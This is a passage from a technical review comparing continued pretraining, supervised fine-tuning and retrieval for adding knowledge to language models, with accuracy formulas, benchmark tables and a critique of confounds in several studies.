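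Grading by another model comes closest to a reader's judgment. Tang, Ni and colleagues' grader matched human judgments on 96.7% of 300 answers, which is still too imprecise for a gap of a point or two between methods to mean much. For comparing CPT with SFT, grading by meaning seems fairest, since SFT's exact-match score partly reflects training to answer briefly.

### Three kinds of held-out question

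The two held-out questions about the library notice are of different kinds, and a question about a document outside the training data is a third kind.

| Test question | Kind of question | After SFT on the five pairs | After CPT on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On what day does the library's main building shut? | New wording of a trained fact | The pairs state the fact | The notice states the fact |
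| What will the new roof cost? | Untrained fact from a trained document | The pairs leave it out | The notice states the fact |
| When will the Tarn Hill Library reopen? | Fact from an unseen document | Absent | Absent |

The right test of what SFT has taught is to ask about trained facts in new words, because a wrong answer then can't be due to the fact being missing from the training data. Wu and colleagues did this in *FineTuneBench* by rewording the questions.

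Questions about untrained facts from a trained document test how much of the document the SFT data covers. A model trained only on pairs should do no better on these questions than it did before training, apart from lucky guesses and facts it can infer. For CPT, the first two kinds of question are the same, so any question about the notice tests it. Jiang and colleagues tested CPT this way on the film articles.

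Questions about a document the model has not seen are useful as a control, though they don't measure how well either method teaches a document's contents. A higher score on them after training suggests that the model learned the answer format or got better at using what it already knew, and a lower score suggests forgetting.

Researchers often write a large set of pairs and hold some out at random, as Kou and colleagues did. The test then mixes the first two kinds. If a share $s$ of the test questions concerns facts that the training pairs also state, the SFT score is

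$$a = s \, a_{\text{trained}} + (1-s) \, a_{\text{untrained}}.$$

If 80% of test questions are about trained facts ($s = 0.8$), a model that answers 60% of those questions and 10% of the rest scores 50%. A model trained on every tested fact could also score 50% by answering only half the questions. The first model needs training questions about more facts, and the second needs more wordings of the same questions, but the overall score doesn't show which kind of training a model needs.

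Writing the two sets with different models, as Yang, Song and colleagues did, reduces the similarity in wording that may have helped the question-answer rewrites in Abonizio and colleagues' experiment, but it does not reveal $s$. To find $s$, someone has to match each test question to the facts in the training pairs and report results separately for the questions that match and those that don't.

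### How a closed-book gain appears with retrieval

In a RAG system, the search step either finds the passage that holds the answer, which is a hit, or fails to, which is a miss. Let $r$ be the share of questions with a hit. Out of $N$ questions, $rN$ are hits, and the model answers a share $a_{\text{hit}}$ of them correctly. The other $(1-r)N$ are misses, with a share $a_{\text{miss}}$ correct. Adding the correct answers and dividing by $N$ gives

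$$\text{accuracy} = r \, a_{\text{hit}} + (1-r) \, a_{\text{miss}}.$$

Suppose retrieval finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model answers 80% of those correctly both before and after training. Its closed-book accuracy is 10% before training and 40% after. If it has the same closed-book accuracy on the questions where retrieval fails, its accuracy with retrieval rises from $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$ to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.76$. The 30-point closed-book gain adds only 3 points with retrieval because only one question in ten depends on the weights.

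The gain is hard to distinguish from noise in the overall scores, because in a test with 750 questions each of the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Reporting hits and misses separately makes the gain obvious, because all of it occurs in the 75 questions that the search missed, where the number of right answers rises from about 8 to 30. *RARE* (2026), a framework for evaluating retrieval, divides questions further, into four groups, by whether the search found all the evidence and whether the model can answer without it. On general Wikipedia questions, retrieval added only seven points to the accuracy of GPT-5 Mini, because the model had already learned much of what the search found.

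The example rests on two assumptions, that training leaves $a_{\text{hit}}$ unchanged and that accuracy on a miss equals closed-book accuracy. Without the first, the change in the overall score is

$$\Delta = r \, \Delta a_{\text{hit}} + (1-r) \, \Delta a_{\text{miss}}.$$

Here a 3.3-point fall in $a_{\text{hit}}$ would cancel the benefit of the 30-point gain in closed-book accuracy. In such a system, a loss of accuracy in reading retrieved text therefore matters far more than an equal gain in accuracy from memory.

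Open-book accuracy also differs from $a_{\text{hit}}$, because the search also returns passages that don't help. *VELD-QA* (2026) measures this difference on questions about long documents with charts. When the top three retrieved pages included every page needed, GPT-6 Astra and several Claude models scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the right pages alone. When a page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 26 and 20 points even with every page present. In most of those errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

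### When a miss is worse than no search

The second assumption fails more often. Many RAG prompts tell the model to answer only from the supplied passages. Fasolino tested Llama 3.1 8B with such a prompt on 37 questions about well-known subjects. The model was right 83.7% of the time without passages, when told to use its own knowledge, and 77.6% of the time with the retrieved passages. With three true but irrelevant passages, it refused to answer in all 147 runs. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered correctly from memory but, given passages, said it had too little information.

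With that prompt, $a_{\text{miss}}$ is zero whatever the weights contain, so a retrieval test cannot detect stored knowledge on the missed questions. The experiment is small and uses one model, but the instruction is common. Yang, Song and colleagues also used it for their RAG scores.

Misleading passages can have a similar effect without any such instruction. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents, which write their own queries, after removing from the index every document that supported the right answer. All of them did worse than they did without search. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly with no search and only 8.0% with the stripped index. For Kimi-K2.6, the two scores were 25.5% and 2.3%.

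*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) proposes a measure of this damage, the parametric override rate. It is the share of questions a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong once it has passages. For MiniMax M2.5, the rate must have been at least 82%. If $o$ is the override rate on missed questions and $k$ is closed-book accuracy on them, then

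$$a_{\text{miss}} \approx (1-o) \, k,$$

leaving aside any questions that the wrong passages happen to help with. At an override rate of one half, the 30-point gain in the worked example shrinks from 3 points to 1.5.

Accuracy when the search misses the right passage can also be higher than closed-book accuracy. Fleshman and Van Durme trained models on news articles and gave them either the right passage every time or one passage from a standard keyword search, which found the right passage about 73% of the time. Llama 3 8B answered 54% of questions correctly with the search, 58% with the right passage and 19% with no passage. If accuracy on hits is also 58%, the formula gives about 43% on misses, more than twice the closed-book figure. This is probably because several articles report the same event, so a passage that counts as wrong can still contain the answer.

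The questions that the search misses are also not a random sample. A search tends to fail when a question shares few words with the passage, and these questions may also be the hardest for a model that learned the facts by continuing the passages. Accuracy on them could then be below the closed-book average even if the wrong passages the search retrieved did no harm.

A search can lower accuracy, so it is worth using only when it beats the model's memory. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) expresses this condition as $r \, a_{\text{hit}} > k$, which treats every miss as a wrong answer. In the worked example the threshold is 72%, so by this cautious rule a model that could answer more than 72% of the questions from its weights would do better without the search. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found several such cases in medicine, where retrieval often lowered the accuracy of models with 7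 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions.

### The first comparison of retrieval with continued pretraining

Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison, on models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. They split the Wikipedia text about recent events into 256-token passages and trained on them for up to five epochs. In one version, they added ten paraphrases of each passage. For retrieval, they searched the same text and gave the model up to five passages per question. The test had 910 questions, and the table gives accuracy in per cent.

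| Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, question only | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| CPT on the passages | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| CPT on passages and paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| No training, with retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| CPT on the passages, with retrieval | 81.0 | 32.6 | 82.0 |
| CPT on passages and paraphrases, with retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

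Retrieval performed much better, and Ovadia and colleagues concluded that it was the more reliable way to add knowledge. They also note that the test suited retrieval unusually well because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage.

The last two rows are more surprising. Training on paraphrases raised Mistral's closed-book score by 10.7 points but lowered its score with retrieval by 4.5. If the closed-book gain carried over to retrieval misses, accuracy on hits must have fallen by at least 4.5 points. Training probably damaged the model's ability to read retrieved passages. In Llama 2, CPT on the plain passages pushed the closed-book score below chance, which suggests more general damage.

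These results are weak evidence of the best that training can achieve, because the runs were short, used few paraphrases, and included no question-answer pairs with the text. In a second experiment on school and university subjects, where the models had already learned part of the material, combining CPT with retrieval sometimes beat retrieval alone.

### Later results with retrieval

Training with EntiGraph improved a model that used retrieval, contrary to the finding that training hurts such models. When both models were given passages retrieved from the articles, the trained one scored 62.6% on the QuALITY questions and the untrained one scored 60.4%. Yang, Band and colleagues report that for 99.6% of questions, at least one of the eight passages in the prompt came from the right article.

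If that figure were $r$, the worked formula would predict almost no gain, because a closed-book improvement of 16.7 points on 0.4% of the questions adds less than a tenth of a point. The reported gain was 2.2 points. But the articles average about 5,000 tokens, so a passage from the right article may not contain the answer. If the retrieved passages lacked the answer for about 13% of questions, that would be enough to explain the gain. Alternatively, training on the stories may have made the model better at interpreting passages from them. The published scores can't separate these explanations.

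Fleshman and Van Durme's test with the right passage can. Their method, RE-Adapt, treats the difference between an instruction-tuned model and its base model as an adapter. They train the base model on the documents and then add that difference back:

$$W' = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha K + \beta \, (W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}}).$$

$K$ holds the changes from training on the documents, and setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to one half worked well. For Llama 3 8B on the news questions, the method raised closed-book accuracy from 19% to 27%. Accuracy rose from 54% to 59% with the keyword search, and from 58% to 64% with the right passage always in the prompt. The last gain cannot come from making up for retrieval misses, because there were none. Some of it may not come from the documents either, because weakening the instruction tuning improved Llama 3's closed-book answers even with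 no new training. On another set of questions, the method lowered accuracy with the right passage from 32% to 30%.

Han and colleagues obtained the largest gains. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on up to 700 million tokens, half question-answer pairs with short explanations and half rewritten documents. For each document, they gave the generator a question to focus on. The search step selected 128 passages, and a second model chose the best eight. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

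| Test | Model | Trained, no search | Untrained, with search | Trained, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (stories) | Llama 3.1 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| QuALITY (stories) | Qwen3 | 70.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| LongHealth (patient records) | Llama 3.1 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| LongHealth (patient records) | Qwen3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | Llama 3.1 | 52.6 | 48.0 | 54.3 |
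| FinanceBench (company filings) | Qwen3 | 55.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six rows, and combining the two was best in all six, averaging 5.9 points above retrieval alone. Some gaps are small given the number of questions, only 150 on FinanceBench. Han and colleagues also report the best of several learning rates for each trained model, which slightly favours training.

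The simple version of the formula can explain the 10.3-point gain on the patient records only if the search missed often. Guessing among the five options gives 20%, so if Llama's closed-book score started at or above that, training could have raised it by at most about 51 points. The search would then have to miss on at least a fifth of the questions. If it missed less often, the trained model must also have read the passages better. The paper doesn't report how often the search found the right passage.

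Tang, Ni and colleagues removed the search step in their test on the 2025 news, so that $r = 1$. They trained a small adapter on each passage, using one rewritten version and three question-answer pairs. They then tested the model with the adapter alone, with the passage in the prompt alone, and with both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over factual and multi-hop questions.

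| Model | Neither | Adapter only | Passage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.5 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8 | 20.3 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

The adapters were almost useless alone but added six to seven points when the prompt already contained the answer. Each training example included the passage itself, so training had also given the model practice in reading. To check whether this practice explained the gain, Tang, Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other sets of multi-hop questions, this time adding the general adapter to the passage-only model. Combining the passage with its own adapter still scored higher in five of six comparisons, though by less than a point in one of them. In the sixth, the model with the general adapter scored seven points higher. The benefit therefore probably comes partly from the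 passage's content and partly from practice.

### When the weights and the passages disagree

Retrieved text can contradict what the model has learned, because a document has changed or one of the two is wrong. Tang, Ni and colleagues tested 900 questions with passages that had key names replaced by false but plausible ones. They also trained the adapters on the altered passages. Models with both the adapter and the passage gave the altered answer more often than models with only the passage. They conclude that training on a text makes a model more faithful to it.

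In that experiment, however, the new training and the prompt supported the same answer, and only the original pretraining conflicted with it. If an organisation trains a model on this year's handbook and then retrieves next year's edition, the new training instead supports the outdated answer. If anything, the experiment suggests that this training would pull the model towards the old edition.

Fasolino's experiment tests stored knowledge against altered text more directly because the model already knew most of the answers. When one of the three passages in the prompt was altered, 36% of the previously correct answers were no longer correct. When all three were altered, the figure was 72%, with a plausible range of about 52% to 92% because there were so few questions. The model repeated the false detail in at most a quarter of its answers and often declined to answer. Its knowledge gave little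 protection, which is unsurprising because it was instructed to rely only on the passages. The prompt can affect how a model handles such conflicts as much as its training does.

### Training a model to read retrieved passages

A developer can also aim the training at $a_{\text{hit}}$ directly. The best-known method is RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), from 2024, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out step by step. Each training example contains a question $q$, the document $d^*$ that answers it and several distractors, which are documents that do not. The target is a chain of reasoning that quotes from the right document, followed by the answer. With $k$ documents in the input, the loss is

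$$L_{\text{RAFT}} = -\ln P_\theta(\text{reasoning and answer} \mid q, d^*, d_1, \dots, d_{k-1}),$$

averaged over the examples. This is SFT with the fact already in the input, so the model probably stores little of it, as in the translation and JSON tasks. What it learns is to ignore the distractors.

In a RAG system, that skill matters more than memory. In the worked example, raising accuracy on hits from 80% to 85% adds 4.5 points to the overall score. Memory would have to raise accuracy on misses by 45 points to add as much. But RAFT should do little for misses, and a closed-book test would probably show hardly any gain.

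A later system, *AccurateRAG* (2025), scores higher than RAFT on the same tests. It used newer models and also fine-tuned the embedding model, which matches questions to passages. That raises $r$ as well as $a_{\text{hit}}$. With Llama 2 7B, the model RAFT used, AccurateRAG still scored higher than a version of RAFT trained without GPT-4's written reasoning.

### What a win for retrieval shows

When an untrained model with retrieval beats a trained model without it, the comparison shows which system answers more questions with that search system, those documents and that amount of training. The trained model may still have learned from the documents. In the experiment of Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral gained more than ten closed-book points from training on paraphrases, although the untrained model with retrieval still scored almost 29 points higher.

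A gain from retrieval is even weaker evidence about training when the two methods use different models. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues (2026) turned a large medical database into text and continued the pretraining of BERT and BioBERT on it. These older models fill in masked words instead of writing answers. For retrieval, they connected the same database to Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy rose by more than three points on one set of medical questions and five on another. That gain doesn't show how much Llama would have learned from training on the same text.

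Five of the six comparisons by Han and colleagues suggest that a retrieval system's lead may also disappear when the model is better trained. Likewise, a trained model may beat retrieval only because the search returns eight passages, sometimes the wrong ones. Giving the untrained model the right document would show how much of the difference comes from the search.

A test of both learning and usefulness needs to run the model before and after training, each time with no passages, with retrieved passages, and with the right document. Comparing the two closed-book scores measures what training added to the weights. Comparing the scores with the right document shows whether training changed how well the model answers from a text it is given. The scores with retrieved passages, reported separately for questions where retrieval found the right document and where it didn't, show how much of either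 change a user would see.

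## Direct comparisons of the two approaches

Several studies have trained the same kind of model with CPT and with SFT and compared the scores. They differ on which method scores higher, and much of the disagreement comes from other differences between the runs.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both runs should have had a chance to learn the tested facts. This is harder to arrange for SFT, because question writers are selective. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found that a model writing questions about its own documents soon stops covering new material and keeps returning to a few prominent passages. Headings and markup also influence what it asks about. A researcher can give both runs the same documents and count this gap as part of SFT, which shows what a user of each method would get. Alternatively, the researcher can test only facts stated in both sets of training data, which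 shows how well each method teaches what it covers.

The amount of training should match too, whether measured by tokens processed or by tokens that count toward the loss. In the library example, one epoch of CPT processes about 120 tokens, all of which count toward the loss, while one epoch of SFT processes about 80, of which 20 count. SFT on the pairs therefore takes one and a half epochs to match one epoch of CPT on the notice in tokens processed, and six epochs to match it in loss tokens. Zhao and colleagues gave every format the same number of characters, and Tang, Wang and colleagues gave every rewriting method the same number of generated tokens. Comparisons of CPT with SFT rarely equalise either tokens processed or loss tokens.

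Each run also needs its own learning rate, because a single untuned rate may suit only one of them. Question-answer pairs usually get a lower rate than documents, and LoRA needs a higher rate than full training. Abonizio and colleagues had to tune their short CPT runs to make them stable, and settled on a warm-up that lasted the first of two epochs.

The starting model matters because training on raw text can damage an instruction-tuned model's ability to answer. In one run by Zhang, Mai and Flek on RepliQA, a set of invented documents, next-token training of all the weights cut the score of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to almost zero. The same training with LoRA raised it from 34.7 to 37.2. A study that included only one of these runs could have found CPT either harmful or helpful, depending on the run.

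Finally, which approach does better can depend on the test. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, using eight question-answer pairs per article. They then tested the model on four held-out questions per article, asked both directly and as fill-in-the-blank sentences, without showing it the article. The table gives the F1 score on the direct questions and the change in recall on the blanks compared with the untrained model.

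| Training data for the adapter | Questions, F1 | Blanks, change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.320 | |
| Pairs and their article | 0.399 | +0.094 |
| Pairs alone | 0.426 | −0.132 |
| Pairs and an unrelated article | 0.456 | −0.028 |

Adapters trained only on question-answer pairs scored higher on the questions than adapters trained on both the pairs and the article, but on the fill-in-the-blank items they scored lower than the model with no training. The adapters with the highest F1 score had been trained on the wrong article, so knowledge of the right article cannot explain their score. Pulici and colleagues conclude that closed-book scores are higher for answers in the format the adapter was trained on.

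A sentence with a blank looks more like an article than a question does, which could favour the adapters trained on articles. But adapters trained on a fill-in-the-blank summary of the article gained only 0.034, too little to distinguish from zero, so training on text that resembles the test doesn't seem to be enough on its own. The experiment is also extreme, with 500 updates on the same eight examples and a loss that covered the questions as well as the answers.

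### Multiple-choice questions about 2024

Yang, Song and colleagues report the largest advantage for SFT. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of 2024 events in the United States and split them into 200-token chunks. For each chunk, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two four-option questions that required combining several facts. The SFT runs trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions, the CPT runs trained on the event descriptions, and both were tested on GPT-4's questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 25%.

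| Model | No training | CPT | No training, with retrieval | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beat continued pretraining (CPT) by about 50 points. It also beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, although only the models with retrieval had access to relevant passages.

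One reason is that the training and test questions came from the same chunks. A chunk of 200 tokens holds a limited number of facts, so four questions that each combine several of them are likely to overlap. The test therefore leaves out a problem that SFT would face with ordinary users, who may ask about facts the training questions didn't cover.

The scoring method probably matters more. The SFT models trained for 20 epochs to pick an option through a classification head, a small added layer that gives each option a score. The other models had no such training. Yang and colleagues scored them by the probability they gave to each of the letters A to D, which a base model may link only weakly to the options. Options written by a language model may also contain clues, for instance if the right one tends to be more specific, and only the SFT models could learn these.

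A second dataset, made up of science questions with eight options, supports this explanation. SFT raised accuracy from 34–46% to 78–87%, depending on the field and the model. Nothing suggests that the training questions stated the facts in the test questions, as they probably did for the 2024 events. The gain of more than 40 points must therefore come largely from learning to pick options or from using science that the model already knew. Training an SFT model on questions about other events and testing it on the 2024 events would show how much of the 2024 result has the same origin.

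CPT may have been at a disadvantage. Its passages were 1,000 tokens long, but the setup shared by both kinds of training cuts every sequence to 300 tokens unless stated otherwise, and the description of CPT mentions no exception. If the cut applied to CPT, the models read only the first 300 tokens of each passage. A new passage started every 800 tokens, so they would have read 300 of every 800 tokens in a long article, or 37.5%. The cut would hardly affect SFT, because a question with four options usually fits into 300 tokens. The description doesn't make clear whether the training program actually cut the CPT passages.

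Even so, the cut cannot explain the whole gap. If the gain from CPT grew in proportion to the amount of training text, full passages would have brought the three models to about 39%, 41% and 50%, still some 40 points below SFT.

The low learning rate is another likely problem. Both methods used LoRA at $10^{-5}$, a thirtieth of the rate that Öncel and colleagues found best for LoRA on a smaller model. Both also trained only two kinds of attention matrix. Learning to pick an option probably takes a smaller change to the weights than memorising a collection, so a low rate would hurt CPT more.

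The description of the CPT run for the science questions is also hard to accept. Training on 17 million sentences for 20 epochs in batches of 16 would take about 21 million updates, or seven weeks per model at five updates per second, so the actual run may have been much shorter. The run changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +2.1 points.

### Documents before questions, or more questions

Kou and colleagues asked for written answers and compared more kinds of training. Their two collections are CC, drawn from a public corpus on mixed subjects, and CCI, which consists of Chinese texts. They compared four ways of training models with three to four billion parameters:

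- Short SFT lasts three epochs on question-answer pairs and starts from an instruction-tuned model.
- Long SFT uses the same pairs and starting model but lasts 11 to 21 epochs.
- CPT then SFT starts from a base model, trains it for 16 epochs on the plain documents, and ends with the same three epochs on pairs.
- Reconstruction then SFT starts from an instruction-tuned model and has it write out documents, given only a reading instruction, the beginning of the text, or a summary or outline. It also ends with three epochs on pairs.

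The table gives the percentage of held-out questions that each model answered correctly or partly correctly, with no document in the prompt.

| Collection and model | No training | Short SFT | Long SFT | CPT then SFT | Reconstruction then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 35.5 | 40.4 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| CC, Phi-4-mini | 13.1 | 24.4 | not tested | no base model | 32.1 |
| CC, Qwen3 4B | 34.3 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 47.7 |
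| CC, SmolLM3 3B | 15.3 | 32.1 | not tested | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| CCI, Llama 3.2 3B | 29.2 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| CCI, Phi-4-mini | 27.3 | 40.2 | not tested | no base model | 46.3 |
| CCI, Qwen3 4B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| CCI, SmolLM3 3B | 34.1 | 52.3 | not tested | 48.9 | 54.6 |

Continued pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beat short SFT in four of six settings. On CC, it scored 2.8 to 7.2 points higher across all three models. On CCI, it scored less than a point higher with Llama, and 3.4 and 6.1 points lower with the other two models.

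Short SFT also had far less training. For Llama on CC, it processed about 13 million tokens, while reconstruction then SFT processed 59 million. Kou and colleagues set the length of long SFT to match that total and chose 16 epochs of CPT to come close to it. On CC, long SFT overtook CPT then SFT for Llama and closed 4.4 points of the 7.2-point gap for Qwen. On CCI, the extra epochs made no difference for Llama and lowered Qwen's score by 2.9 points, though it stayed above CPT then SFT. At roughly equal training length, long SFT and CPT then SFT each scored higher in two of the four comparisons.

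The pairs in this experiment teach more than short factual answers would. The answers are full paragraphs, and a pair averages about 300 tokens, including the question and the prompt format. The answers will therefore include some facts from the documents that no question asks for. But without a count of the test questions that concern facts stated in the training pairs, it's unclear how much of SFT's shortfall comes from missing coverage.

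The starting model matters less than one might fear, at least for Llama. Kou and colleagues repeated CPT then SFT from the instruction-tuned Llama and got 38.7% on CC and 52.9% on CCI. The lead of 2.8 points over short SFT on CC then splits into two parts:

$$38.3 - 35.5 = \underbrace{(38.3 - 38.7)}_{\text{starting model}} + \underbrace{(38.7 - 35.5)}_{\text{CPT stage}} = -0.4 + 3.2.$$

On CCI, the starting model accounts for 0.8 points and the CPT stage for −0.1. In the one other run of this kind, Phi-4-mini on CC, the CPT stage raised the score from 24.4% to 31.2%. These three runs are the cleanest test of whether CPT adds anything to three epochs of SFT, and it clearly did in one. There are no such runs for Qwen and SmolLM, which showed the largest swings in the table. With both orders of training, the models also lost much of their ability to follow instructions, which these scores don't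 measure.

Differences of two or three points mean little here. Each result comes from one training run, and the models sampled their answers at random. The two tests had 750 and 575 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about two points. Two judge models agreed 85% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

Qwen's results on CCI should be considered separately because it answered 70.6% of the questions before any further training, while the other three models answered 27% to 34%. Kou and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the source documents before further training. Qwen predicted them best, needing 0.74 bits per byte of text, while the others needed 0.84 to 1.02. Qwen may have been pretrained on similar text or even some of the same documents, although this measurement can't prove it. Further training can teach such a model little and can easily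 disrupt what it already knows, so CPT's poor result with Qwen on CCI is weak evidence of how well CPT teaches unfamiliar facts.

Reconstruction then SFT beat short SFT in all eight settings, by 0.4 to 7.7 points, and beat long SFT in three of four. However, Kou and colleagues tried five mixtures of reconstruction tasks in each setting, and the one they chose always had the highest score on the test questions. If they used those questions to choose it, the reported scores are somewhat too high. Reconstruction scored about the same as CPT from the same instruction-tuned model for Llama and Phi on CC, and 5.7 points higher for Llama on CCI.

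Larger Qwen models also gained from reconstruction. On CC, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.7% with short SFT and 57.5% with reconstruction then SFT. The corresponding scores were 54.8% and 60.5% with 14 billion parameters, and 56.4% and 63.9% with 32 billion. There are no long SFT runs at these sizes, so part of the gain may come from more training.

Better pairs helped about as much as adding documents. Kou and colleagues also replaced the pairs with the same number of synthetic pairs, made separately for each model. Training on these for three epochs raised the CC scores by an average of 4.8 points over short SFT, compared with 5.5 points from adding a CPT stage, using the instruction-tuned run for Phi.

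Documents might help because an answer can presuppose things the model doesn't know. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the training examples of ten SFT datasets into multiple-choice questions and tested the trained models on them. On average, the models had failed to learn 15.3% of their own training examples, even though the loss had stopped falling. Xue and colleagues attributed some of these failures to missing background knowledge. For these, they retrieved about 20 documents for each unknown person, thing or concept and continued pretraining on a mixture of one part retrieved text to four parts general text. Here CPT complements SFT by adding facts from outside the SFT data.

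Hou and colleagues tested PIT, which trains on both documents and questions, and SFT on pairs alone. On their 776 unfamiliar documents, SFT averaged 14.1% over the three kinds of question, and PIT averaged 11.2%. On the documents that contradicted the model's earlier knowledge, SFT scored 19.4% and PIT scored 15.9%. Self-Tuning, which also trains on the documents, scored above 24% on both sets of documents. The pairs differed between methods, so this is only rough evidence, but it suggests that including the documents does not guarantee a better result.

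### The same text under both losses

The studies above change the training text and the loss together. *Synthetic Knowledge Ingestion* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating them. It used GPT-3.5 to write questions about articles one sentence at a time, then trained Llama 2 7B on the results. In the SFT runs, the question was the prompt and the loss covered the response. In the CPT runs, the question and response formed one plain text, and the model learned to predict all of it.

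The table gives F1 scores on 200 questions each from Natural Questions, BioASQ (biomedical questions), and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts). Where two scores appear, SFT comes first and CPT second.

| Training text | BioASQ | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.082 | 0.136 |
| Original articles, CPT only | 0.219 | 0.166 | 0.242 |
| Ordinary question-answer pairs, SFT only | 0.235 | 0.150 | 0.203 |
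| Question and short answer, one sentence at a time | 0.357, 0.269 | 0.218, 0.184 | 0.266, 0.205 |
| Question and source sentence | 0.436, 0.294 | 0.217, 0.178 | 0.258, 0.226 |
| Question, source sentence and short answer | 0.271, 0.211 | 0.201, 0.188 | 0.252, 0.218 |

SFT did better than CPT in all nine comparisons on the same text, by 0.056 on average. Both methods used the same facts, starting model and test, and both ran for three epochs.

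The comparison still favours SFT in two ways. First, the prompt asked for answers of at most 20 words and F1 rewards brevity, which SFT teaches more directly than CPT on text in this form. Second, both methods had the same basic learning rate, but the CPT runs used a variant of LoRA that trains one of the two added matrices at a much higher rate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues do not report tuning either setting.

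How the pairs were written made at least as much difference as the loss. Writing them sentence by sentence instead of from a whole article raised the SFT scores on the three sets by 0.122, 0.068 and 0.063. Changing from CPT to SFT on the same short pairs raised them by 0.088, 0.034 and 0.061. A comparison of only ordinary pairs and original articles would have been almost a tie, with SFT ahead on one set and CPT on the other two. With 200 questions, an average F1 score can easily be off by 0.02 or 0.03.

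### Forty short passages

*Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B on 40 short science passages, half about discoveries made after the model's training and half containing plausible falsehoods. One run used next-token training on the raw passages alone, which Choi calls "SFT" but is CPT. The other run trained on the same passages plus 211 question-answer pairs, which the model had written and checked against its own knowledge, and 21 notes about claims it had flagged as doubtful.

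Choi asked the model 21 questions about the discoveries 50 times each, sampling the answers at random. The model answered 26.9% correctly before training, 29.3% after training on the passages alone, and 31.1% after training with the questions. Even if all the answers were independent, the 1.8-point difference between the two training runs would have a standard error of about 2 points.

Accuracy on individual facts changed much more, and in both directions. The model named the right material in a question about graphene 6% of the time before training, 28% after training on passages alone and 54% after questions were added. For a gene linked to morning sickness, the figures were 28%, 16% and 80%. But on a question about keratin that the model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 90% after passages alone and 68% after questions were added. Adding questions seems to have improved recall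 of some new facts but weakened recall of older ones.

Choi's main argument for training with questions uses a different measure, the perplexity on a paraphrase of a passage divided by the perplexity on the original. A model that has memorised the exact wording predicts the original much better than the paraphrase, so its ratio is high. The ratio was 2.204 before training, 2.194 after the best run on passages alone and 2.098 after the best run with questions. Choi takes this as evidence that questions teach meaning without memorisation.

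A model with a lower ratio hasn't necessarily learned more. Multiplying the ratio by the perplexity on the original passages estimates the perplexity on the paraphrases, though only roughly, because the published ratio may be an average over passages. The estimate is about 18.8 before training, 15.4 after training on the passages alone and 16.2 after training with questions. At a higher learning rate, with one epoch for each run, it is about 13.3 after training on the passages alone and 15.1 after training with questions. By this estimate, training on the passages alone helped the model more even on reworded text, but also made it memorise more of the original wording.

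Choi varied the learning rate for both runs, which most of the other studies didn't do, but chose the number of epochs by this ratio and not by the answers to questions. The training questions also differed from the test. They mostly checked whether a mechanism described in the passage was plausible, and the trained model did not learn exact figures and dates. When Choi removed the passages and trained on the questions and notes alone, the scores on new facts barely changed, so the test was too coarse to show what the passages contributed.

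### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main comparisons and, for each, the difference between runs that most limits the result.

| Study | Setup | Winner | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Song and colleagues | CPT or SFT on events of 2024, three models with 7 billion parameters, four-option questions | SFT, by about 50 points | Only the SFT models practised picking options, and CPT may have read only part of the text |
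| Kou and colleagues | CPT then SFT against three epochs of SFT, two collections, three small models | CPT then SFT, in four of six settings | SFT had far fewer tokens and a different starting model |
| Kou and colleagues | CPT then SFT against 11 to 21 epochs of SFT, two models | Two wins each | Different starting models |
| Kou and colleagues | Reconstruction then SFT against three epochs of SFT, four small models | Reconstruction then SFT, in all eight settings | More tokens, and the best of five mixtures |
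| Hou and colleagues | PIT against SFT on pairs alone, Qwen3-4B | SFT, by about three points | Different pairs in each run |
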